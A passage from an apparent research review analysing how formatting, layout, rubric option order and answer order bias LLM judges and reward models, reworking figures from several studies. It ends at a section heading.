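If that is how style works, it should have little influence when the reward model detects a large difference in content. The safety results fit this prediction. Skywork-Reward's hard scores were 34% in chat, 28% in mathematics and 31% in code. Its safety score must have been about 93%, since the overall hard score of 46.6% is the average of the four domains. Style favored the wrong answers no less strongly in safety, where the most lopsided comparison pairs a correct answer of 25 tokens with a wrong one of 438 tokens in markdown. But the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is much easier for a reward model to detect than a subtle slip in a proof.

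It is still unclear whether style affects only the cases where a reward model would otherwise pick at random, but in mathematics it may well do little more. Skywork-Reward scored 66% on these problems when the styles matched. Suppose, roughly, that it reliably picks the right answer in some cases and picks at random in the rest, getting half of those right. It would then be reliable in 32% of cases. If style affected only the random picks, the hard score could fall to 32% but no lower. The actual hard score was 28%, so random picks that style made wrong could account for nearly all of the drop.

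In the chat domain, by contrast, the more elaborate presentation must have overturned many correct verdicts that Skywork-Reward and FsfairX had reached without guessing. Skywork-Reward scored 80% with matched styles, so by the same reasoning it identified the better answer without guessing in 60% of cases, and its hard score should have stayed above 60%. It was 34%. FsfairX fell from 72% to 19%, well below its floor of 44%. Nemotron, a much larger model, fell from 75% to 52%, just above its floor of 51%, so swayed guesses could account for its whole drop. The split between guesses and other verdicts is crude, since there is no sharp line between the two, but a lower bound doesn't depend on it. Skywork-Reward's fall of 46 points means that changing the style turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in at least 46% of the chat comparisons.

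All of these drops combine the effects of length, detail and markdown, and there is less evidence for markdown alone. Zhang and colleagues' examples of GPT-4 changing its verdict after bold text was added to the worse answer show that markdown can overturn a correct verdict, but not how often it does. Matched pairs don't provide that rate either, since a win rate measures only how consistent a preference is. It is reasonable to conclude that presentation as a whole often overturns correct verdicts when the error is hard for the grader to spot, but how much of this effect markdown could produce by itself is uncertain. The best place to look is the code domain of RM-Bench, comparing correct plain answers with incorrect markdown ones, because the two are nearly the same length.

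## Experiments on graders that score one answer at a time

A pairwise judge can compare an answer with bullets directly to one without them. Most rubric graders score each answer separately, so formatting affects them only if it changes the score they give to the same words.

### Blank lines, extra spaces and indentation

Dev and colleagues at the research institute RAND ran this test on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The texts came from three benchmarks. PERSUADE supplied the school essays, which the judges marked from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, which test whether chatbots give harmful help, the judges mostly answered yes or no. The researchers' software, the Judge Reliability Harness, made three layout changes to each text and submitted exact duplicates and paraphrases. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected mark.

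| Benchmark | Blank lines | Extra spaces | Indentation | Exact duplicates | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (1 to 6) | 35% | 52.5% | 40% | 37.5% | 60% |
| HarmBench (yes/no) | 62% | 55% | 50% | 68% | 72% |
| FORTRESS (yes/no) | 72.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 83% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes harm reliability more than wording changes do. Paraphrases did score higher than any of the layout changes on PERSUADE and HarmBench, but the conclusion looks weaker when we compare each result with its repeat baseline, the exact duplicates. Only HarmBench then supports the claim, with the three layout tests averaging 56%, about 13 points below the duplicates. On the PERSUADE essays, they average 42.5%, which is 5 points above the duplicates. On FORTRESS, layout changes lowered the score by about 5 points and paraphrasing lowered it by 26, the largest drop in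 the table.

The samples are also small, and Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They report using ten texts per benchmark, but the layout scores on HarmBench are all multiples of one fifteenth (such as 53.3% and 93.3%), which suggests 15. With four judges, ten texts give 40 verdicts. If these were all independent, the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of about 22 points, or about 18 points with 15 texts. Even the largest layout drop, 18 points for indentation on HarmBench, is only about as large as the smaller of these margins.

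### What the accuracy figures measure

The paper describes the duplicates test in two ways. In one, the harness compares a judge's marks for identical texts with each other, which would measure consistency. In the other, every test measures how often the judge's mark matches an expected mark. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a judge that always marks one point too low is perfectly consistent but never gives the expected mark.

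On the duplicated essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected marks but missed them by 0.9 points on average. It ranked the essays almost as the answer key did, so part of the error seems to come from applying a different standard. A low score on duplicates therefore doesn't prove that a judge is inconsistent.

If the second description is right, the duplicates still provide the judge's accuracy on unaltered text as a baseline. But comparing two accuracy rates shows only the net effect of a layout change. If extra spaces turn two correct marks into wrong ones and two wrong marks into correct ones, accuracy stays the same even though four marks have changed. The better measure is the share of marks that change with the layout, minus the share that change when the judge grades the same unaltered text again.

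Llama 4 Maverick's scores on HarmBench show how hard the published figures are to interpret. Its highest score on any test, 93%, came with extra spaces, and its lowest, 38%, came with exact duplicates. The two tests probably used different items or different measures. Otherwise, inserting spaces would have changed the model's verdict on more than half of the responses and nearly always corrected it.

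For the essays, Dev and colleagues also report how far the marks were from the expected ones, which is more informative than the share of exact matches. Averaged over the four judges, the error was 0.5 points with extra spaces, 0.7 with changed indentation, 0.8 on exact duplicates and 0.95 on paraphrases. Two of the three layout changes therefore led to smaller errors than either paraphrasing an essay or leaving it unchanged.

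Blank lines are the exception, with an average error of 1.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rose from 0.4 on duplicates to 1.3 on essays with altered blank lines, and Claude's rose from 0.9 to 1.7. Llama's error was nearly the same in both cases. The larger errors could be a real effect of layout, since paragraph breaks help to show how an essay is organised. They could also come from the editing, because GPT-4o mini rewrote the essays and might have corrected students' spelling. A reviewer found the edits acceptable, but using a script that inserts blank lines and changes nothing else would rule out this second explanation.

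### Why a six-point scale shows more movement

Dev and colleagues attribute the low scores on PERSUADE to its six possible marks. Part of the reason is that random guessing gives the expected mark 17% of the time with six options and 50% with two. To correct for this, we can subtract the chance rate from a judge's score, then divide by the difference between a perfect score and the chance rate. On exact duplicates, the corrected score is 25% for PERSUADE and 36% for HarmBench, much closer together than the raw scores of 37.5% and 68%. FORTRESS still has a much higher corrected score, at 67%.

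The other reason is that a finer scale has more boundaries for a mark to cross. Suppose essays are spread evenly over a six-point range of quality, and a layout change lowers a judge's impression of each by 0.2 points. The mark changes for any essay that was less than 0.2 points above a boundary. That is 5 × 0.2 / 6 = 17% of essays on a scale with five boundaries, but 3% with the single boundary of a yes/no verdict. Safety verdicts may change even less often, because a plain refusal and working instructions are both far from the boundary.

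A yes/no verdict can stay the same even when the judge's assessment has changed. A change in the verdict has greater consequences, because a harmful response may pass as safe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. This shows that yes/no verdicts are not always stable, but style includes more than layout, so the figure does not measure the effect of white space or markup alone.

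### The order of the score options

Order can affect the score even when a judge sees only one answer, because a rubric usually lists the possible scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing from this list is much like answering a multiple-choice question. A judge that tends to pick the first or last option will give different scores when the list runs from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5.

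This is difficult to detect with a fixed list. If a judge often chooses the last option and the last option is 5, the answers may simply be good. Xu and colleagues therefore graded every answer with ten versions of a five-point rubric. Five versions rotate the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five rotate the reverse order. Each score appears exactly twice in each place. Suppose a judge chooses by content alone and gives score $s$ to a share $p_s$ of the answers. The share of its choices that fall on any one place is then

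$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} \frac{2}{10}\,p_s = \frac{1}{5},$$

whatever the quality of the answers. Any systematic departure from 20% is a position effect.

Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges on four datasets, two of which, HANNA (short stories) and SummEval (news summaries), have human ratings. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last options. The last two columns show how much the correlation with human ratings improved when the researchers averaged over the ten balanced orders instead of using the standard order ten times.

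| Judge | HANNA, first / last | SummEval, first / last | Gain on HANNA | Gain on SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% / 18.9% | 27.8% / 16.8% | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% / 20.6% | 20.3% / 21.1% | +0.021 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% / 21.2% | 20.9% / 23.7% | −0.009 | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% / 24.3% | 18.4% / 22.9% | +0.076 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% / 24.9% | 21.6% / 24.3% | −0.004 | +0.035 |
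| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% / 29.3% | 11.5% / 31.4% | +0.070 | +0.027 |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last option more than twice as often as the first, GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. If these preferences also hold for the usual list of scores, which ends with the highest, Gemma-3-27B will give scores that are too high and GPT-OSS-20B will give scores that are too low.

A two-point rubric makes small shifts in a judge's assessment less visible, but it doesn't remove the position effect. Five of the six judges showed a stronger effect with two options than with five. For Gemma-3-27B, the average effect with two options corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41%, rather than an even split. A likely reason is that a middling answer fits neither description well, so position has more influence on the score.

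Some rubrics ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, and the order of these criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rated the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its own average when this criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The order also affected GPT-OSS-120B, even though that model had almost no preference among the score options.

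### Balancing the option orders, and the cost

The proposed correction averages the scores over the balanced orders. For a rubric with $n$ scores, this takes $2n$ calls per answer, or ten for a five-point rubric and 18 for a nine-point one. On a five-point rubric, the five forward rotations alone put each score in each position once, so half the calls are enough if position is the only concern. Adding the reversed lists also balances which scores come before which.

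Balancing spreads the choices a judge makes by position evenly over the scores, but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a judge picks the last option 10% of the time regardless of content and otherwise gives the correct score $s$. With the usual list, the last option is always 5, so the judge's average score is $0.9s + 0.5$. With balanced orders, the last option is 3 on average, so the average score is $0.9s + 0.3$. Balancing therefore lowers the average score by 0.2 points, which matters if an answer needs a 4 to pass, but it doesn't change the ranking of the answers or their correlation with human ratings.

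This helps explain why removing a position effect may not bring a judge closer to human raters. Xu and colleagues found that balancing gave a statistically significant gain over the fixed order in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. They argue that balancing helps when the judge is strongly biased, but the table supports this only loosely. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B had the strongest bias and gained 0.027, while Qwen3.5-9B had a much weaker bias and gained 0.050.

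Some of the gain probably comes from averaging different scores for the same answer. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten calls with the same list produced nearly the same whole number each time, while ten different lists gave scores that could average to a decimal. Consistent with this, ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones.

Three of the balanced orders captured 70% of the gain and five captured 87%, while repeating the fixed order ten times captured only 8%. Three orders are a sensible choice for ranking answers, since scoring 1,000 answers then takes 3,000 calls instead of the 10,000 needed for ten orders. When a score has to clear a fixed threshold, a full set of rotations is safer, because three random orders can easily put the top score near the end of the list every time.

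Simpler changes to the prompt reduced the position effect less. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, and rewriting the list of options as prose made the position effect about 20% stronger. Including two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by a third. Neither a higher temperature nor more reasoning removed it.

Xu and colleagues also report that the top-ranked of four candidate answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when they replaced the fixed order with the balanced average. They attribute the change to the order of the options, which is doubtful because two of four candidates will often tie for first place on a five-point scale with whole marks, and averaging over ten orders breaks such ties. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position effect, the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Separating the effect of order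 from that of tie-breaking would require comparing the winners under two different sets of ten orders, but Xu and colleagues compare the balanced set only with the fixed order.

### Layout and scalar reward models

A reward model that outputs a number does not choose from a list of options. Its score also barely changes when it grades the same text again, because it computes the score without sampling any words. Layout can still affect the score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this with answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score the better answer higher. They altered the text in 28 ways, a few of which concern layout.

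One change puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer, and another puts spaces around every punctuation mark. A third applies only to RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct solution always has its final result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always has it under the heading "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats. The table shows the accuracy of seven reward models before and after each change.

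| Reward model | Quotation marks | Spaced punctuation | Exchanged answer formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 92% → 92% | 91% → 90% | 93% → 80% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% → 92% | 90% → 88% | 91% → 86% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 73% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 87% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 98% → 91% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% → 74% | 71% → 69% | 55% → 53% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 94% → 95% |
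| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 79% → 77% | 85% → 82% | 91% → 71% |

Quotation marks and extra spaces made little difference, but this is limited evidence of robustness because both answers in a pair received the same change, and a penalty that affects both equally can't alter their ranking. If quotation marks lowered every answer's score by one point, a good answer that led by half a point would still win when both answers had them, but would lose when only the good one did. Wu and colleagues found that some of their 28 changes shifted scores drastically but hardly reduced accuracy.

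Exchanging the answer formats is more revealing because it moves a feature from the correct solution to the wrong one. Both Skywork models lost about 20 points of accuracy, so roughly a fifth of the problems went from a correct ranking to a wrong one. The scores of correct solutions fell and those of wrong solutions rose. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward models overfit to particular answer formats. A box around the result doesn't indicate whether it is right, though boxes may well be more common in the correct solutions in these models' training data. InternLM2's accuracy didn't fall, so the dependence is avoidable.

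Wu and colleagues also compressed Python code by removing unnecessary white space. The change in accuracy ranged from a 3-point gain to an 18-point loss, but the tool they used also renamed variables, so the losses can't be attributed to layout.

### What single-answer grading avoids and what it keeps

When a judge grades answers separately, their display order can't affect the scores, and the judge doesn't have to choose between two versions that differ only in format. It may still favor markup. FsfairX and ArmoRM score each answer on its own, yet in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs they scored the bold version higher at least 95% of the time.

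The number of points that rubric graders add for headings, bullets or bold text is largely unknown. Dev and colleagues changed only white space, and Xu and colleagues changed only the rubric, so neither experiment measured it. Measuring it would require matched pairs of answers, with each version scored separately and several times, preferably on a scale fine enough to show differences of a fraction of a point.

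Such a bias toward bullets would distort a comparison between models more than a bias toward one of the score options. If the grader uses the same rubric for every answer, a bias toward one score option raises or lowers all the scores by roughly the same amount, so the ranking mostly stays the same. A bias toward bullets raises only the scores of answers that have them. A model that habitually writes in bullets would therefore score higher on every question, and shuffling the rubric would not remove this advantage.

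## Experiments that swap the order of two answers

Results from 2026 seem to conflict on how much answer order affects a judge's verdict in pairwise comparisons. One study reports that position bias is negligible, while a benchmark finds that a typical judge reverses its decision on about two in five pairs when the answers are swapped.

### The first swap tests

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). They had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. By choosing the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of the 80. The verdicts from the two orders conflicted less often when the answers' scores were further apart.

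Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of similar quality. GPT-4 chose the same winner in both orders on 65% of the pairs. It favoured the first-shown answer on 30% and the second-shown answer on 5%.

### How much depends on the pair

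Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and collected over 150,000 verdicts. The questions came from MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The judges compared each model's answer with a fixed baseline: Vicuna-13B's answer on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench. The table gives five of the judges' scores for position consistency and preference fairness, which is negative when a judge leans towards the first answer.

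| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | +0.22 | 0.69 | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

A judge's position bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of the DevBench pairs when the answers were swapped, almost always favouring whichever answer came second.

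Shi and colleagues conclude that the quality gap between the answers strongly affects position bias, while the length of the answers hardly matters. However, they calculate the gap from the same verdicts as the consistency, so some of the relationship is built in. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders and $l$ the share that it loses in both. The win rate counts every inconsistent or tied pair as half a win, and the gap is the distance of the win rate from one half:

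$$\text{gap} = \left| w + \frac{1 - w - l}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \right| = \frac{|w - l|}{2}.$$

Consistency is at least $w + l$, which can't be smaller than $|w - l|$, so it is at least twice the gap. A gap of 0.4 guarantees a consistency of at least 80%, whatever causes the inconsistent verdicts.

Better evidence comes from a test that sets the quality gap between answers before the judging starts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions. They had 13 judges compare all 15 pairs per question in both orders. In the easier set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the two orders gave different results.

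| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Average of all 13 judges | 14.7% | 41.3% |

All 13 judges were less consistent on the harder set. The inconsistency rates are higher than flip rates would be, because they also count pairs where the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. Such changes are probably more common when the two answers are similar, which would explain some of the increase.

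The rates also include random variation, since the judges ran at their default temperatures. In a smaller check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues present inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3-8B as evidence of position bias. A judge with no order effect can be inconsistent on at most two-thirds of pairs, which is the rate for picking among "first", "second" and "tie" completely at random. Only the Llama 3-8B rate is above that limit, so it is the only one that proves position bias without repeated runs in the same order.

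Feng and colleagues ran the whole test ten times with Qwen3-4B as the judge, and its inconsistency rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. If they used the harder set, where the rate was 39%, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points over its 9,750 pairs. So mostly the same pairs must have come out inconsistent each time, which points to order as the cause. A larger Qwen model had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so chance may have played a bigger part there.

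People aren't fully consistent on these pairs either. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to judge answers to 50 questions and found inconsistency rates of 14.5% on the easier set and 33.2% on the harder one. Different students judged the two orders, so these rates combine any order effect with ordinary differences of opinion. The rates therefore show how hard the pairs are but don't measure people's position bias.

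### Negligible, or two pairs in five?

Soumik measured position bias with 50 pairs of identical answers. Each judge could choose A, B or a tie. All five judges had a bias score of at most 0.04, which means that they chose one slot at most two more times than the other. Soumik calls position bias negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, has reduced it since 2023.

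Lech Mazur (2026) reached a very different result with the *LLM Position Bias Benchmark*, which he says he built because GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first answer in his everyday comparisons. Each judge reads two lightly edited versions of the same story and either picks one or declines to choose, then does the same with the order swapped. At the launch in April 2026, the median judge switched to the other story in 45% of the pairs where it picked a winner both times. On average, judges chose the story shown first in 63% of the verdicts that named a winner.

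By June, the benchmark had 193 story pairs and results for 36 models. The median flip rate was 41.3%, and the mean first-shown rate was 64.3%. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort flipped on 66.3% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 flipped on 27.4%. With 193 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points even if a judge chooses a winner every time, so the difference between these two models is far too large to come from sampling error.

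Many models had position bias in 2026, so it probably had not disappeared by 2025. More likely, identical answers are a poor way to test for it.

### Quality gap plus position offset

Suppose that a judge's choice depends on two quantities. The first is the quality gap $d$, which is how strongly the judge favours answer A over answer B because of their content. The second is the position offset $\beta$, which is how strongly it favours whichever answer comes first. Measure both in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A rather than B. Then

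$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \begin{cases} d + \beta & \text{if A comes first,} \\ d - \beta & \text{if A comes second.} \end{cases}$$

As with the mirrored markdown pairs, the average over the two orders is $d$, and half the difference between them is $\beta$.

The judge can also call a tie. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, add a third quantity, $\tau$, for the pull towards a tie. With A shown first, the three verdicts have probabilities in the ratio

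$$P(A) : P(\text{tie}) : P(B) = e^{(d+\beta)/2} : e^{\tau} : e^{-(d+\beta)/2}.$$

(Their $d$ and $\beta$ are half the size of the ones here, which makes no difference to the predictions.)

When the answers are identical, $d$ is zero and a sensible judge has a very strong pull towards a tie. With an offset of $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 4$, a judge calls a tie 96% of the time, picks the first answer 3% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its bias score is about 0.02, well within Soumik's range.

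The same judge might next compare two lightly edited stories that it considers equally good. The texts visibly differ, so the pull towards a tie is weaker, say $\tau = -1$. The judge then picks the first story 63% of the time, the second 23% and calls a tie 14%. Its bias score rises to 0.40 although its offset hasn't changed. A test with identical answers mainly measures whether the judge recognises that they are identical.

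A large quality gap also hides the offset, as the next table shows for a judge with $\beta = 1$. The table leaves out ties and assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent.

| Quality gap $d$ | A wins when shown first | A wins when shown second | Flip rate | First-shown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 29% | 61% |
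| 4 | 99% | 95% | 5% | 52% |

A flip rate therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs it compares. The same judge could look almost unbiased on a benchmark that compares strong models with weak ones, but badly biased on one that compares two samples from the same model. GPT-4's consistency was 65% in Zheng and colleagues' test with two GPT-3.5 answers and 82% in Shi and colleagues' test with answers from many models. This difference fits the prediction, although the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4.

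### The same judges on real answers

The two 2026 studies differ in their texts and prompts as well as in how similar the answers are, so comparing them can't prove this explanation. Soumik's results on MT-Bench are a better check, because they come from the same five judges as the test with identical answers.

Each judge graded 400 pairs of real answers in their original order and then again with the order swapped. When the two verdicts disagreed, Soumik recorded a tie. Subtracting the wins that remained from the wins in the original order therefore gives the number that the judge did not confirm after the swap.

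| Judge | Wins for the first-shown answer not confirmed | Wins for the second-shown answer not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 214 (16%) | 8 of 174 (5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 of 212 (13%) | 6 of 171 (4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 161 (14%) | 11 of 141 (8%) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 30 of 205 (15%) | 23 of 181 (13%) |
| GPT-4o | 48 of 210 (23%) | 30 of 176 (17%) |

Between 9% and 20% of the original wins disappeared, depending on the judge. Some of these changes must be random, and some are from a win to a tie. The GPT-4o figures may be slightly too high because nine of its pairs have no combined verdict.

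Random changes should affect both columns about equally, which is roughly what happened with Llama. Random changes can't easily explain the results for the two Gemini models, which failed to confirm wins for the first-shown answer more than three times as often as wins for the second. So two of the five judges clearly leaned towards the first answer on real pairs, even though their scores on identical answers were close to zero. This is position bias in the ordinary sense, and it contradicts the claim that the bias is negligible, although Soumik distinguishes position bias, measured on identical answers, from "position sensitivity", meaning that verdicts change with the order.

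Soumik's identical-answer test also doesn't support the suggestion that models have improved since 2023, because the earlier test by Zheng and colleagues used similar answers rather than identical ones.

### Flips with and without a direction

A judge can flip by picking the first-shown answer both times or the second-shown answer both times. Call the shares of pairs with these two results $F$ and $S$. The flip rate is $F + S$. If the judge names a winner in both orders on every pair, a consistent pair gives one verdict to each position, so the first-shown rate depends only on the difference between $F$ and $S$:

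$$\text{first-shown rate} - 50\% = \frac{F - S}{2}.$$

This difference is the directed part of the flips. The rest are undirected because flips towards the first answer cancel out flips towards the second. With a typical flip rate of about 41% and a first-shown rate of about 64%, $F$ would be about 35% and $S$ about 6%. These are approximate because the flip rate is a median and the first-shown rate is a mean. The first-shown rate may also include verdicts from pairs on which the judge declined to choose in the other order.

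In the June results, GPT-5.4's flips went almost entirely towards the first story, which implies a first-shown rate of around 80%. Random variation could not have produced its flip rate of 66.3%, because a judge with no order effect would flip between two decisive verdicts at most 50% of the time, and would reach 50% only if it chose at random.

Qwen3.5-122B flipped on 51.7% of pairs, which doesn't look much better, but its preference for the first position was only mild. It flipped towards the first story on roughly 33% of pairs and towards the second on 19%, so it picked the first story about 57% of the time overall. A judge that ignored the stories and picked the first one 57% of the time would flip towards the first on 0.57² = 32% of pairs and towards the second on 0.43² = 18%. Qwen's results are nearly the same, which is what one would expect if it had almost no stable preference between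 the stories.

Verdict flips that favor neither position overall can also come from real order effects that differ from pair to pair, perhaps because the opening of one version affects how the judge reads the next. Judging each pair repeatedly in the same order would provide a baseline for distinguishing these order effects from random choice.

If an evaluation always puts the new model's answer second, GPT-5.4's directed flips count against the new model on every close question. Qwen's flips would bias the comparison less, but many of its verdicts would carry little information about which story was better.

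A judge can also get a low flip rate by declining to choose. In the April results, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but coverage of only 55%. Mazur considered ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best performers because they combined low flip rates with good coverage. A judge that declines the closest pairs isn't necessarily worse, since "too close to call" may be the right verdict on two versions of one story. But its flip rate is measured on easier pairs than that of a judge that always chooses.

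### Judges that favour the second answer

Most of the models in the story benchmark favor the story that comes first. Mazur reports that judges on average rated a story 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when it came first. This average hides exceptions such as Mistral Large 3, an outlier that favored the second story.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the strongest preference for the second answer. Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three judges compare pairs of news summaries from SummEval in both orders. The judges ran at temperature 0 and replied with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. The table covers only what the paper calls biased samples, which exclude ties and pairs in which the same summary won in both orders.

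| Judge | Biased samples | First summary chosen both times | Second summary chosen both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

If the counts cover all 1,000 pairs in the dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 79% of them. Those verdicts provide almost no information about the summaries.

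The counts also allow a rough estimate of each judge's position offset. In the model with $d$, $\beta$ and $\tau$, both kinds of flip involve one vote for A and one for B. When a tester divides one probability by the other, the quality gap and the pull towards a tie cancel out:

$$\frac{F}{S} = \frac{e^{d+\beta}}{e^{d-\beta}} = e^{2\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{F}{S}.$$

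For GPT-4o mini, this gives ½ ln(27/273) = −1.16. Zhang, Meng and colleagues fitted their full model, which also includes human ratings, and estimated −0.57 on a scale where values are half as large as here, which is equivalent to −1.14. With an offset of that size, the judge would pick the first of two equally good summaries in only 24% of its decisive verdicts.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same rule gives −0.29. The fitted estimate is −0.22, and its uncertainty range includes zero. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the fitted estimate is −4.7, but the exact size means little because only one pair went the other way. The fitting method can also be quite inaccurate for large offsets. In a simulation with a true offset of 2.0 on the paper's scale, the estimate was 1.40.

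The single-letter format may have made these preferences stronger than they would be in ordinary use, since the judge couldn't compare the summaries in writing before it chose. The result is a reason for caution about this model with this prompt, but it doesn't show that Claude models in general favour the second answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so on DevBench, but Claude Sonnet 4, if anything, leaned towards the first on MT-Bench, so knowing who developed a judge doesn't replace testing it.

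### From story pairs to rubric grading

Story pairs are useful for exposing a position offset because the quality gap is small and there is no correct answer to make the choice easy. They are therefore a reasonable stand-in for some comparisons during training, when a judge has to choose between several samples from one policy. Feng and colleagues' harder set is closer to this situation because one model wrote all the answers. It also includes mathematics and factual questions, so the high rates of inconsistency aren't limited to fiction.

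The story benchmark can't measure how often answer order makes a judge choose the worse answer. A flip proves that the judge was inconsistent, but neither choice is wrong if the two versions are equally good. Measuring these errors would require pairs in which one answer is known to be better, but by a small enough margin for the offset to overcome.

Swapping the stories also can't show how a rubric grader behaves when it scores each answer separately. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the score options and criteria affects such a grader, but a story swap doesn't change that order. The 0.26-point bonus for the first story is more relevant to a rubric grader that reads two answers in one prompt and scores each. It shows that asking for numerical scores doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of coming first.

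A rubric could reduce the problem in pairwise grading by giving real differences more weight. With criteria such as whether a proof is valid or a required fact is present, the judge may find a large gap between answers that would otherwise have seemed equally fluent. Feng and colleagues tested a related idea by having a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair, which they call "situational preference". But if 16.1% is a relative reduction, a judge that was inconsistent on 40% of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 34%. Shifting criteria would then not be the main cause, unless the rubric corrected only a small part of the shifting.

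Results from pairwise tests also transfer poorly to separate scoring because the two methods often disagree about the same answers. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's separate scores matched its pairwise verdicts on 78% of the easier pairs but only 42% of the harder ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 69% and 33%. Some of this disagreement probably arises because separate scores can tie where the pairwise judge names a winner. A developer who plans to use separate rubric scores still needs to test them directly, because a low flip rate in pairwise comparison is no evidence that they are reliable.

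There is also a gap in the evidence on longer answers. Mazur hadn't tested longer stories when he launched the benchmark, and he suggested that length might matter less because judges can decline to choose. Shi and colleagues found only a weak relationship between length and position bias, but their answers came from chat questions and short software documents. It is still unclear how order affects a judge that has to keep track of one long report while processing another.

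## Evidence from human votes and public leaderboards

The experiments so far control what differs between two answers, but many of them use rewritten text, and most of the graders are models. On public leaderboards, people ask their own questions, compare two answers as the models wrote them, and vote. But nobody controls the other differences between the answers, such as their length, their accuracy or the strength of the models that wrote them.

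### Markup in winning and losing answers

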